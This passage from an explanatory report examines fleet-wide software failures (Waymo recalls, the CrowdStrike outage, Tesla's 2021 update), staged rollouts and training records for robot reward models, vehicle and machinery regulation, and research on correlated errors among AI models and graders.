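Suppose the correct values are C = 10 and H = 2. With cones in view and p = 0.7, the expected penalty for entering is 7, which is more than H, so the car stays out. If the software fails to recognise the cones and sets p at 0.1, the expected penalty drops to 1 and the car enters. The car also enters if p is still 0.7 but C is wrongly set at 2.5, because 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, which is less than H. A bystander would see the same manoeuvre in both cases. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs hazards.

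The school-bus fault fits the same kind of model, and Waymo's description of it is more precise. Let q be the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, I the cost of blocking it and S the cost of driving off while the stop arm is out. The car moves when

qI > S

If S is larger than I, the car stays stopped whatever the value of q, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If I is larger than S, the car behaves well as long as q stays low. On this reading, the priority was already wrong before August 2025, and the new prediction method exposed the error by raising q. Waymo's remedy supports this reading, because it stops the software from putting clearing the way above staying stopped for the bus.

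This kind of hidden error resembles the one in the cube-stacking experiment, which did harm in only one of three layouts. A mistaken preference may do no harm until something else changes, and a developer who tests only the changed part can miss the error.

The resemblance is limited, because a priority can get into driving software in several ways. An engineer can write it as a rule or set it as a number. Software can also learn it by imitating human drivers or by training on scores from a reward model. Any of these could have led to the behaviour on 18 May. Waymo's report does not identify which one did, and its field for the cause of the defect is blank. The wording of the remedy, "more appropriately prioritize", could describe an edited line of code or a retrained network. The wording Wilkins quotes for the November recall, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, reveals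 even less about priorities.

To trace such a priority to a reward model, an investigator would need to show that the training scores favoured entering closed lanes and that correcting the scores stopped the behaviour.

### One fix for the whole fleet

A shared driving system spreads repairs as well as faults. A taxi company with thousands of human drivers could not correct a bad habit in all of them within two weeks. Waymo has done something similar with its cars more than once, and it can restrict the fleet even faster.

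| Fault | Cars | How the correction reached them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicles | 444 | New software, 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | No further collisions in Waymo's report of February 2024 |
| School buses | 3,067 | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | More violations; NHTSA is reviewing the remedy |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits and changed maps, all on 20 April 2026 | Final remedy still in development when Waymo filed in May |
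| Freeway work zones | 3,871 | New software, 16 to 29 June 2026 | Eleven entries into closed lanes in October and November |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips since mid-November 2026 | Final remedy still in development at the end of November |

The flood recall shows the advantage most clearly. One empty car drove into water, and on the same day Waymo changed the operating limits of 3,791 cars, including thousands that had never encountered a flood. Waymo could do this without knowing why the software had slowed the car instead of stopping it, because the company only had to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. Keeping them off freeways works the same way. California's order applies only within the state, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in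 Phoenix, Miami and Austin. City-street service continued, as did freeway tests with trained people behind the wheel.

Such restrictions reduce service, and an operator may refuse them, as Waymo did when Austin's schools asked for a pause. They are also more practical for some faults than for others. A company can suspend freeway trips for a while, but its taxis can hardly avoid every city street where a school bus might stop.

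Repairing the software is harder, because the company has to find the right cause. If the autumn entries had the same cause as the spring ones, the June update did not fully remove it. If they had a different cause, the update may have worked but still left the cars unable to handle closed lanes. The recall system puts some pressure on the manufacturer to keep working on a repair. After the flood recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, because the interim limits did not meet that requirement. The recall query on school buses puts stronger pressure on the company, because NHTSA can examine whether a completed remedy worked.

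A company whose robots learn from a reward model could send them all a corrected policy overnight, as Waymo sends new driving software. But if the reward model still gave high scores to the wrong behaviour, the next round of training could bring it back. The company would also have to correct the scores and any recordings that the model had wrongly accepted. This is an inference from how such training works, and no recall has tested it.

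### A good average with clustered failures

Waymo's strongest defence is its overall safety record. According to Potter, the company claims that on its driverless miles it has had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than cars with human drivers. These are Waymo's own figures, but differences this large are hard to dismiss. Suspending the whole service could therefore lead to deaths or injuries if passengers went back to human drivers.

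The recalls do not contradict these figures, partly because the figures count only crashes with injuries. The 13 entries into work zones in spring and the 11 into closed lanes in autumn caused no such crashes, so they leave the injury average unchanged. They still exposed road workers to danger, and an injury count cannot show whether harm was avoided through safe driving or luck.

The other reason is that an average does not depend on how failures are grouped, as the variance formula for 1,000 robots showed. Suppose two fleets each cover a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes a year. The first fleet has 18 every year. The second has 8 a year for nine years, then 108 in the tenth, after a bad update. Both average 18 a year, 82 per cent fewer than human drivers. The second fleet would look safer than the first for nine years, but in the tenth it would do worse than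 human drivers.

High mileage can also make people too confident about the risk of a rare bad update. Each release could put a fault in every car at once, so the relevant count for this risk is the number of releases. Suppose a company had installed 50 releases without a disaster. If every release carries the same independent risk, the chance of a disaster with the next one could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, however many miles the cars had driven. The true risk is probably much lower for a company that tests each release before installing it and restricts the fleet after the first warning signs, as Waymo did the day after the Bay Area entries. But the evidence for a lower risk comes mainly from the quality of the tests and the speed of the response, and mileage adds little to it.

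Not every accident involving a driverless car points to a fault of this kind. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle near an elementary school. Waymo reported minor injuries, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. The investigators may find that the software should have driven more cautiously near a school, a fault that every car in the fleet would share, or that even a careful driver could not have avoided the child. The average accident rate over millions of miles is a good way to judge scattered accidents that a careful driver could not have avoided.

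Potter reports that before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must prove to the state's DMV that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

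## Releasing updates in stages: the CrowdStrike outage and Tesla's withdrawn update

Many software companies use staged rollouts to keep a faulty update from reaching a whole fleet. They send each update to a small group of machines, called a canary group, check the results, and then release it to larger and larger parts of the fleet.

Two companies have published detailed accounts of updates that went wrong, though neither update involved a reward model. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. In October 2021 the carmaker Tesla sent a faulty update to fewer than 12,000 cars and began replacing it about a day and a half later.

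### One file and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's program Falcon monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. New versions of Falcon go to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sends out small data files, called channel files, with patterns of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company introduced staged releases and customer control for these files only after the outage.

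The fault had been in Falcon since February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the links Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of the new patterns had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch caused no trouble in the four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April, because each had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon did not need to look up a value for that field.

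On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets, one with a specific pattern in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and reached an invalid memory address, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Macs and Linux computers kept working, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, though many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

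### Why the checks passed the file

CrowdStrike checked each channel file with a program called the Content Validator, which compared the new patterns with their definition. The definition listed 21 fields and the patterns had 21, so the validator found no mismatch. The mistake was in the definition, which did not match what Falcon supplied, and the validator missed it because it relied on the same definition as the patterns.

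The automated tests missed the fault because the 12 fixed test cases CrowdStrike had chosen all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March also passed. The company released the July patterns without first running them in Falcon because it trusted the March test, the validator and the four earlier releases. But none of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success didn't show that the field worked. Microsoft's certification programme tests each version of Falcon only with the channel files that exist at the time.

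A canary group of one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have exposed the fault, because the new file caused a crash the next time Windows notified Falcon of the relevant activity.

CrowdStrike has since changed Falcon to check that a value exists before reading it, so the same mismatch would no longer crash a computer. The company now also tests every new set of patterns and releases it in stages, starting with a canary group. Between stages it waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and performance. Staging alone would have made the outage much smaller. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the affected computers and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

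### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

After 05:27, no more computers received the faulty file. Computers that had already crashed still had it on their disks, and many crashed again on restarting before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike advised customers to connect a computer by cable before restarting it, because a cable would get it online faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, somebody had to remove the file by hand, and might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted.

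CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took ten days. The company introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July and reports that, compared with the week before, more than 97 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July.

A robot could get stuck in the same way if a new policy crashed its main computer at every start. To prevent this, a developer can keep the previous policy on the robot, along with a small separate program that restores it after several failed starts. This program must not depend on the new policy or on a network connection.

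When a policy has learned from wrong scores, by contrast, the operator can replace it within minutes, but no crash alerts the operator that it needs replacing.

### An authentic file can still be wrong

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon accepts channel files only over a connection with the expected security certificate. Falcon also calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each file and compares it with the hash CrowdStrike supplied. These checks make it very hard for an attacker to substitute another file, but they did not stop the faulty file on 19 July because it was the one CrowdStrike had meant to send.

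Many companies also pin versions, specifying exactly which version of a program to use and changing it only deliberately. Some of CrowdStrike's customers had done this by keeping Falcon one or two versions behind the latest. This did not protect those whose version dated from February or later, because the new channel file went to both old and new versions.

A robot company could make a similar mistake by pinning its policy but letting its training software download the latest version of a public reward model. Two training runs with the same settings might then score the same behavior differently. Pinning the reward model prevents this, but it also keeps any error in that version.

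A software bill of materials lists the programs and libraries in a product, so that people who find a fault in a library can check which products contain it. A list of the software on a robot would usually not help to trace a reward model, because it would include the robot's policy but not the reward model used to train it.

### What a training record would let an operator undo

To trace a scoring error, an operator needs a record of how each policy was trained. The record should identify the starting policy, the exact version of the reward model and the recordings used. For each recording, it should include the score and whether a person, a sensor or a model assigned it. It should also include the instruction's wording and the pass threshold, since changing either can change the result. A separate list would show which robots run which policy.

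In a hypothetical case, a company discovers that version 3 of its reward model accepts refrigerator doors left slightly ajar. Version 3 scored the training of policies 12 to 15. The company used a corrected version 4 for policy 16, but started training from policy 15 and reused the old recordings. A search for version 3 alone would find policies 12 to 15 but miss policy 16, which is now running on the robots. If the company also traces each policy's starting point and recordings, it will find policy 16 and see that policy 11 was the last one unaffected by the faulty scores.

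The company could then return the robots to policy 11, have people or door sensors recheck the accepted recordings, and train again from there. It couldn't subtract the bad scores from policy 16, because their effect is spread across the network's weights along with everything else the policy has learned. Going back to policy 11 would also discard real improvements, but the company could use the list of robots to keep policy 16 on those that never handle refrigerators in the meantime.

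The written part of such a record takes little storage. If 1,000 robots each make 100 attempts a day and each attempt takes 200 bytes, the log grows by 20 megabytes a day. The videos take far more space, but the operator needs them to rescore the attempts. In a fleet that updates its policy continuously, as AgiBot's 16 robots did, the operator would also have to save a copy of the policy at regular intervals to have a clean version to return to.

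None of this helps until somebody notices the error.

### Tesla's faulty update of October 2021

Tesla's customers noticed a faulty update within hours. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company released new software late on Saturday 23 October to a limited group with early access to Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that Tesla says does not make a car autonomous. Claims Journal (2021) identifies the release as version 10.3. On Sunday morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings and sudden braking.

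The update had disrupted communication between two computer chips in the car. When a car woke from a standby mode in which one chip was asleep, the networks that analyse video could run irregularly. They sometimes gave wrong speeds for other vehicles, and the car then warned or braked for a collision that wasn't about to happen. Cars left in standby overnight would have woken from it for their first drive on Sunday, which fits the timing of the reports.

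Within hours Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, Tesla turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, went back to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday Tesla decided to issue a formal recall of 11,728 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

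Tesla could reverse the update quickly because the cars still worked and could receive software. But the cars on which Tesla had disabled emergency braking also lacked it in real emergencies until the corrected version arrived. The limited release kept the fault away from Tesla's other customers. However, 11,728 cars is a large canary group for a fault that can cause a rear-end collision, and a smaller one would probably have revealed it too.

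### How large a canary group has to be

Suppose an error occurs in a fraction p of attempts, and somebody notices each error with probability d. If attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts produce no noticed error is

(1 − pd)ⁿ ≈ e^(−npd)

For a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one, this has to fall to 5 per cent, which gives

n = ln 20 / (pd) ≈ 3 / (pd)

The table applies this to a canary group of 50 robots that each do 200 tasks a day, or 10,000 attempts a day in total.

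| How often the error occurs | Every error noticed (d = 1) | One in 10 noticed | One in 100 noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 attempts | less than an hour | about a third of a day | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 days | about 8 years | about 82 years |

In Tesla's case p and d are both unknown, but the number of reports gives an idea of their combined effect. In two days Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a group of about 900 cars would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one report in two days.

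Waymo's school-bus fault would have been much harder to find through a staged release. It led to one police citation per 35 car-years, so a canary group of 100 cars would have needed about a year to reveal it.

Releasing an update to everyone finds rare errors sooner. A fleet of 1,000 such robots does 200,000 tasks a day and would probably reveal a one-in-a-million error within 15 days. On average, the number of errors up to and including the first noticed one is 1/d, whatever the size of the group. What a small group reduces is the number of further errors before the operator can withdraw the update. If N robots do a tasks a day each and withdrawal takes T days, that number is

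NapT

With p = 1 in 100 and a delay of one day, the full fleet would make 2,000 further errors and the canary group 100. With p = 1 in a million, the full fleet would make 0.2 and the canary group 0.01. A canary group is therefore most useful against frequent faults and faults that affect many machines at once, like CrowdStrike's. For rare, independent errors, the operator has to rely more on limiting the harm each error can do, for example by capping the force a robot can use.

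The old policy often makes the same error already, so the operator has to detect an increase. In the opening refrigerator example, an update raised the share of doors left ajar from 20 to 25 per cent. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 1,800 attempts with each policy would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting this at the 5 per cent significance level. Fifty robots on the new policy would make that many attempts in less than a fifth of a day, and robots on the old policy would supply the comparison, but someone would have to measure the doors.

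### Measuring the trial independently

If the reward model that trained a policy also scores the trial, d is close to zero for the reward model's own errors. In the refrigerator example, a year of trials would produce 3.65 million attempts and no recorded errors of this kind, and an operator who promoted every update that improved the score would promote this one. CrowdStrike's validator had the same weakness because it checked the new patterns against the definition that contained the mistake.

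A contact switch on each door could provide an independent measurement. Fitting one in every customer's kitchen may be impractical, but a trial with 50 robots needs only 50 switches. The formula leaves out that a small canary group can have better instruments than the fleet, which raises d.

People can also inspect a sample. If they watch 2 per cent of 10,000 daily attempts and each video lasts half a minute, watching takes 100 minutes a day. Even if they catch every error in those videos, d is only 0.02, so they would probably find a 1-in-100 error in a day and a half but might need 150 days to find a 1-in-10,000 error. The sample should include attempts that the reward model confidently scored as successes. For the refrigerator, inspectors would also need to look at the door itself.

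The operator also has to count each type of failure separately, because success and wrong-object failures can rise together, as they did in the drawer experiment. The check Luo and colleagues ran before training can indicate which types of failure to watch in the trial.

Customer complaints are independent of the reward model, but they depend on how easy the fault is to notice. A driver feels a car brake for no reason, but someone whose robot leaves the refrigerator slightly open may not notice until the milk goes off, and may then blame the refrigerator instead of the robot.

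### Conditions that the trial does not include

All these calculations assume that the error can occur at the trial sites. If it occurs only with a worn door seal and none of the 50 kitchens has one, p is zero however long the trial lasts. Suppose 1 per cent of all kitchens have such a seal. The chance that 50 randomly chosen kitchens include none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the trial would need about 300 kitchens.

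Choosing the sites deliberately could solve this, but running the same 50 robots for longer would not. A developer who knows that seals wear out can include old refrigerators. Similarly, CrowdStrike's canary group has to include Windows computers, because a trial on Macs alone would have found nothing wrong with the July file.

Choosing the right trial sites can't cover some conditions, because they depend on the season or on how people use a machine over time. A trial in July does not show how a robot handles door seals stiffened by January cold. An operator can create some of these conditions artificially, such as by cooling a seal, but only after thinking of them. Because some risk remains, there is good reason to keep measuring after the full release and to keep the previous policy available.

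### When waiting does harm

Staging also delays good updates, which matters most when an update corrects something dangerous. CrowdStrike had a reason to send its channel files quickly, since a new attack may reach a customer within a day.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots illustrates the trade-off. The fleet causes two accidents a day, which a new policy would prevent. Testing the policy on 50 robots for three days leaves 95 per cent of the fleet without it, so about 2 × 0.95 × 3 = 5.7 accidents happen that an immediate full release would have prevented.

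But the new policy might also contain a fault. Suppose the fault would cause 1,000 accidents if the whole fleet received it at once and 50 if only the canary group did, and that the trial has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If b is the probability that the policy contains such a fault, the trial prevents an average of b × 0.95 × 950, or about 900b, accidents. The three-day trial is worth running if b is above about 0.6 per cent, which is a low threshold for an update that engineers wrote in a hurry.

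A shorter trial can delay an update much less and still catch the most obvious faults. A ten-minute trial on a few hundred computers would probably have kept CrowdStrike's faulty file from reaching the rest. Operators can also restrict the machines immediately and take longer to repair the software, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into flood water. The extra time lets them check that the repair works, which matters because some of Waymo's repairs did not.

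### Whether update rules would register a new reward model

UN Regulation No. 156 sets requirements for vehicle software updates. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates, but not warehouse arms or household robots. The regulation does not govern Waymo's American fleet because the United States has not joined the 1958 agreement behind it.

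*UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's English text, requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing updates, with a certificate that lasts up to three years. For every update, the manufacturer must record the purpose, the functions that may change, the software versions before and after, and the vehicles meant to receive it. It must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. The regulation's definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, so a data file like CrowdStrike's would probably count if it were meant for a car.

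Under the requirements, a vehicle must be able to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, after a "failed or interrupted update". This wording probably would not cover CrowdStrike's file or Tesla's release, because both installed successfully and caused trouble afterwards. The technical requirements also do not include a staged rollout.

Replacing a reward model would not count as an update, because the regulation defines software as part of an electronic control system, and a reward model on a training computer is not part of the vehicle's control system. The manufacturer would have to start keeping records when it prepared a new policy for the cars. The record would identify the policy but would not have to identify the reward model used to train it.

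UN R156 also requires the manufacturer to show that its methods of verifying and validating software are appropriate. An approval authority could use this requirement to ask whether the reward model that trained a policy was also used to judge its tests. Much would depend on the authority, because the regulation does not mention training. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) would not change this, because it concerns identification numbers for approved software.

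New rules for driverless vehicles may go further. On 28 July 2026 the UN Secretary-General received a draft regulation on automated driving systems (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless enough of the countries in the agreement object within six months of the notification. UN News (2026) reports that the rules require audited safety management throughout a driving system's life cycle. That includes development, so an auditor would have better grounds to ask about reward models. In October the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan could cover withdrawing an update and restoring an earlier version across a fleet.

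For robots in factories and homes, the more relevant law is the EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that the regulation counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component. A developer would therefore have to consider whether a policy performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person approaches. The reward model would not perform that function on the machine, even if the policy had learned from it when to stop.

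The regulation can also require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes this as a physical or digital change, made after the machine has entered use, that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and the risk must be serious enough to require additional protective measures.

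Changing the reward model alone would not meet the first condition, because the machine stays the same until it receives a new policy. Even the new policy might not meet it if the manufacturer had planned regular updates from the start. But if a customer retrained a robot with a reward model the manufacturer had not foreseen, and the new policy moved the arm faster so that the workplace needed a guard rail, the customer might have made a substantial modification. According to Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023), a person who does so takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment. Because the change in the robot would trigger these obligations, a harmful scoring error could already have reached it by the time they applied.

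On 24 July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends its AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write them, and Taylor Wessing expects it to do so by 2 August 2028 (*The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The requirements could oblige manufacturers to record which reward model and data produced each policy, and to reassess a policy when either changes.

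## Whether different AI models make different mistakes

A staged release limits how many robots receive a bad policy, but it doesn't change the reward model used to train that policy. An operator might hope that a second reward model would reject failures that the first wrongly accepts. A regulator might hope that companies with different reward models would not all teach their robots the same fault. Both outcomes are less likely the more often different models err on the same cases. Researchers have studied this mostly in hiring, lending and language models. They have found a good deal of overlap, but disagree about how much comes from the models and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

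### Two firms and one ranking

In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model. People usually worry that a rare shock will hit all of them at once, as a disease can destroy fields planted with a single crop variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

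In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from an algorithm that gives every customer the same list.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. The figures below use the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order divides its probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, a recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent.

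| What the firms use | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 2.241 each |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its recruiter | 2.282 with the algorithm, 2.227 with the recruiter |
| Both use the algorithm | 2.239 each |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but when both use it, both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. This happens because if the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms pass that person over, whereas a second recruiter would judge the candidates independently. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4 per cent of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6 per cent of the time when they use separate recruiters.

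The loss in this example is only about 0.1 per cent, but Kleinberg and Raghavan describe another case in which it is about 4 per cent. They also show that sharing makes no difference in one common ranking model, and that in another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

Much of this argument does not apply to robots, because they do not compete for the same candidates. A robot that closes a refrigerator does not stop a robot in another kitchen from doing the same. If one reward model trains the best policy for each robot individually, using it for all of them also gives the best average performance.

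Two parts of the argument apply to reward models. First, each company has a good reason to choose the most accurate reward model available, so an industry can become a monoculture without anyone intending it. Second, a second check is less useful if it repeats the first, whether a recruiter is reading applications or a reward model is rechecking attempts. The argument does not address whether failures cluster, which can make a fleet riskier without changing its average failure rate.

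### Which shared parts matter

Companies often share parts of a system and not the whole. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems with shared components, such as training data or a base model, will more often all fail the same people. To test it, they calculated

H = (share of people whom every model fails) / (product of the models' failure rates)

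If two models each fail 10 per cent of people, and their failures are independent, they would both fail the same 1 per cent of people by chance. If they actually both fail the same 3 per cent, then H, the observed rate divided by the rate expected by chance, is 3.

The tests of shared training data used records of 1,000 German credit contracts and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. Each model predicted a different fact about the same person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample of the same size. Bommasani and colleagues ran each comparison 25 times with each of four types of model.

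Sharing the records generally raised H but barely changed the individual error rates, so a developer who tested each model alone would not have noticed. There were exceptions, and the gap in H closed as the samples grew, because large samples from one source resemble each other even when drawn separately. By the same reasoning, reward models trained on two large collections of robot videos from the same laboratories could have similar blind spots even if the collections shared no recordings.

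Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how often models failed together. In one experiment, models predicted from photographs of celebrities whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models started from CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and text from the web, while others were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. The models trained from scratch failed together more often than the CLIP-based models, contrary to the hypothesis. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch had all learned quirks of the celebrity photographs.

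The way developers adapted the foundation model also affected how many failures the resulting models shared. Models shared more failures when developers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a final layer than when they retrained all of it, and the same was true of a language model. But sharing more parameters did not always mean sharing more failures. One method left 99.92 per cent of the language model's parameters unchanged, yet it produced models whose results were about as alike as those of fully retrained models.

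RoboReward and Robometer are both built on Qwen3-VL, which is a good reason to test them for shared errors but does not prove they have any. Their overlapping training data is a stronger reason for concern, because shared data had a more consistent effect in these experiments than a shared base model. A developer who switched to a reward model with a different base could still get the same errors if both models had learned from the same recordings.

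### The same wrong answer

The largest set of measurements comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
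|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm. Some of the pairs that agreed most had an obvious connection, such as two versions of Meta's Llama. But one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

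Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added about 8 points, and models of similar size also agreed more often. According to the regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. This makes it harder to combine accuracy with independence. The questions may partly explain the effect, because accurate models mostly miss the hard ones, and if the official answer is mistaken, they will all be marked wrong together.

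Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most. A reward model might likewise accept a sugar bowl that a robot fetched instead of a cup, if the reward model and the robot's policy come from related VLMs.

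The agreement figures do not apply to a reward model that outputs only success or failure. The only error such a model can make on a failed attempt is to label it a success, so two models that are both wrong about the attempt always agree. The useful measure is how often both are wrong on the same attempt.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something closer to this. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation r, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

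k / [1 + (k − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The denominator is the factor by which correlation increased the variance of a fleet's daily failures. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. A common error was to report a contradiction where most people saw none. Kohli also had the models choose the better of two chatbot answers, a task much like producing synthetic preferences. On that task, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

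### Forecasts with a shared outcome

The highest correlations come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which Spiro asked three models for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a correlation of 0.82. The errors of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.75 with GPT-4o's and 0.74 with Claude's. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

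That conclusion is too strong, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. Consider two forecasters who know nothing and never communicate. Each gives forecasts scattered around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the questions turn out to be yes. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

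0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

This is higher than any of the three measured values, even though the forecasters share nothing. Spiro points out that correlations between human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common flaw. The models are several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

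### Predicting which models fail together

A developer choosing between models would like to know which ones fail together before testing them on the task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two answers together. If C(x) is the compressed size of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined, the distance is

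[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance between two answers is small if one helps the compression program to compress the other, as when both use the same phrases in the same order. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters of each answer and removed the part of the distance that was predictable from the shuffled versions. This left differences in how the models arranged their text.

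On ten separate benchmarks, pairs of models that arranged their text more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly so on only four. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared wrong answers.

A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation, and it weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when Tieman and Markou used stronger measures of meaning. The method could help a developer shortlist general-purpose VLMs that explain their verdicts in words. Developers cannot apply it directly to RoboReward or Robometer, which output scores.

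### Hard cases or shared flaws

Different models can make the same errors simply because some cases are hard. Suppose two reward models score videos of 1,000 failed attempts. In 500 videos the failure is obvious, and each model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of them. In the other 500 the robot's arm blocks the view, and each model wrongly accepts 50 per cent. Assume the models err independently within each group.

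Each model accepts 300 failures in all, or 30 per cent. Both accept the same failure 130 times, 5 times in the clear videos and 125 times in the obstructed ones, compared with the 90 expected if their errors were independent across all the videos. The correlation between their errors is 0.19 and is due entirely to the blocked view.

Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. If one of three wrong options accounts for 70 per cent of wrong answers and the other two for 15 per cent each, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 53.5 per cent of the time. This is much closer to the 60 per cent on Helm than to the 33 per cent that Kim and colleagues used as their baseline.

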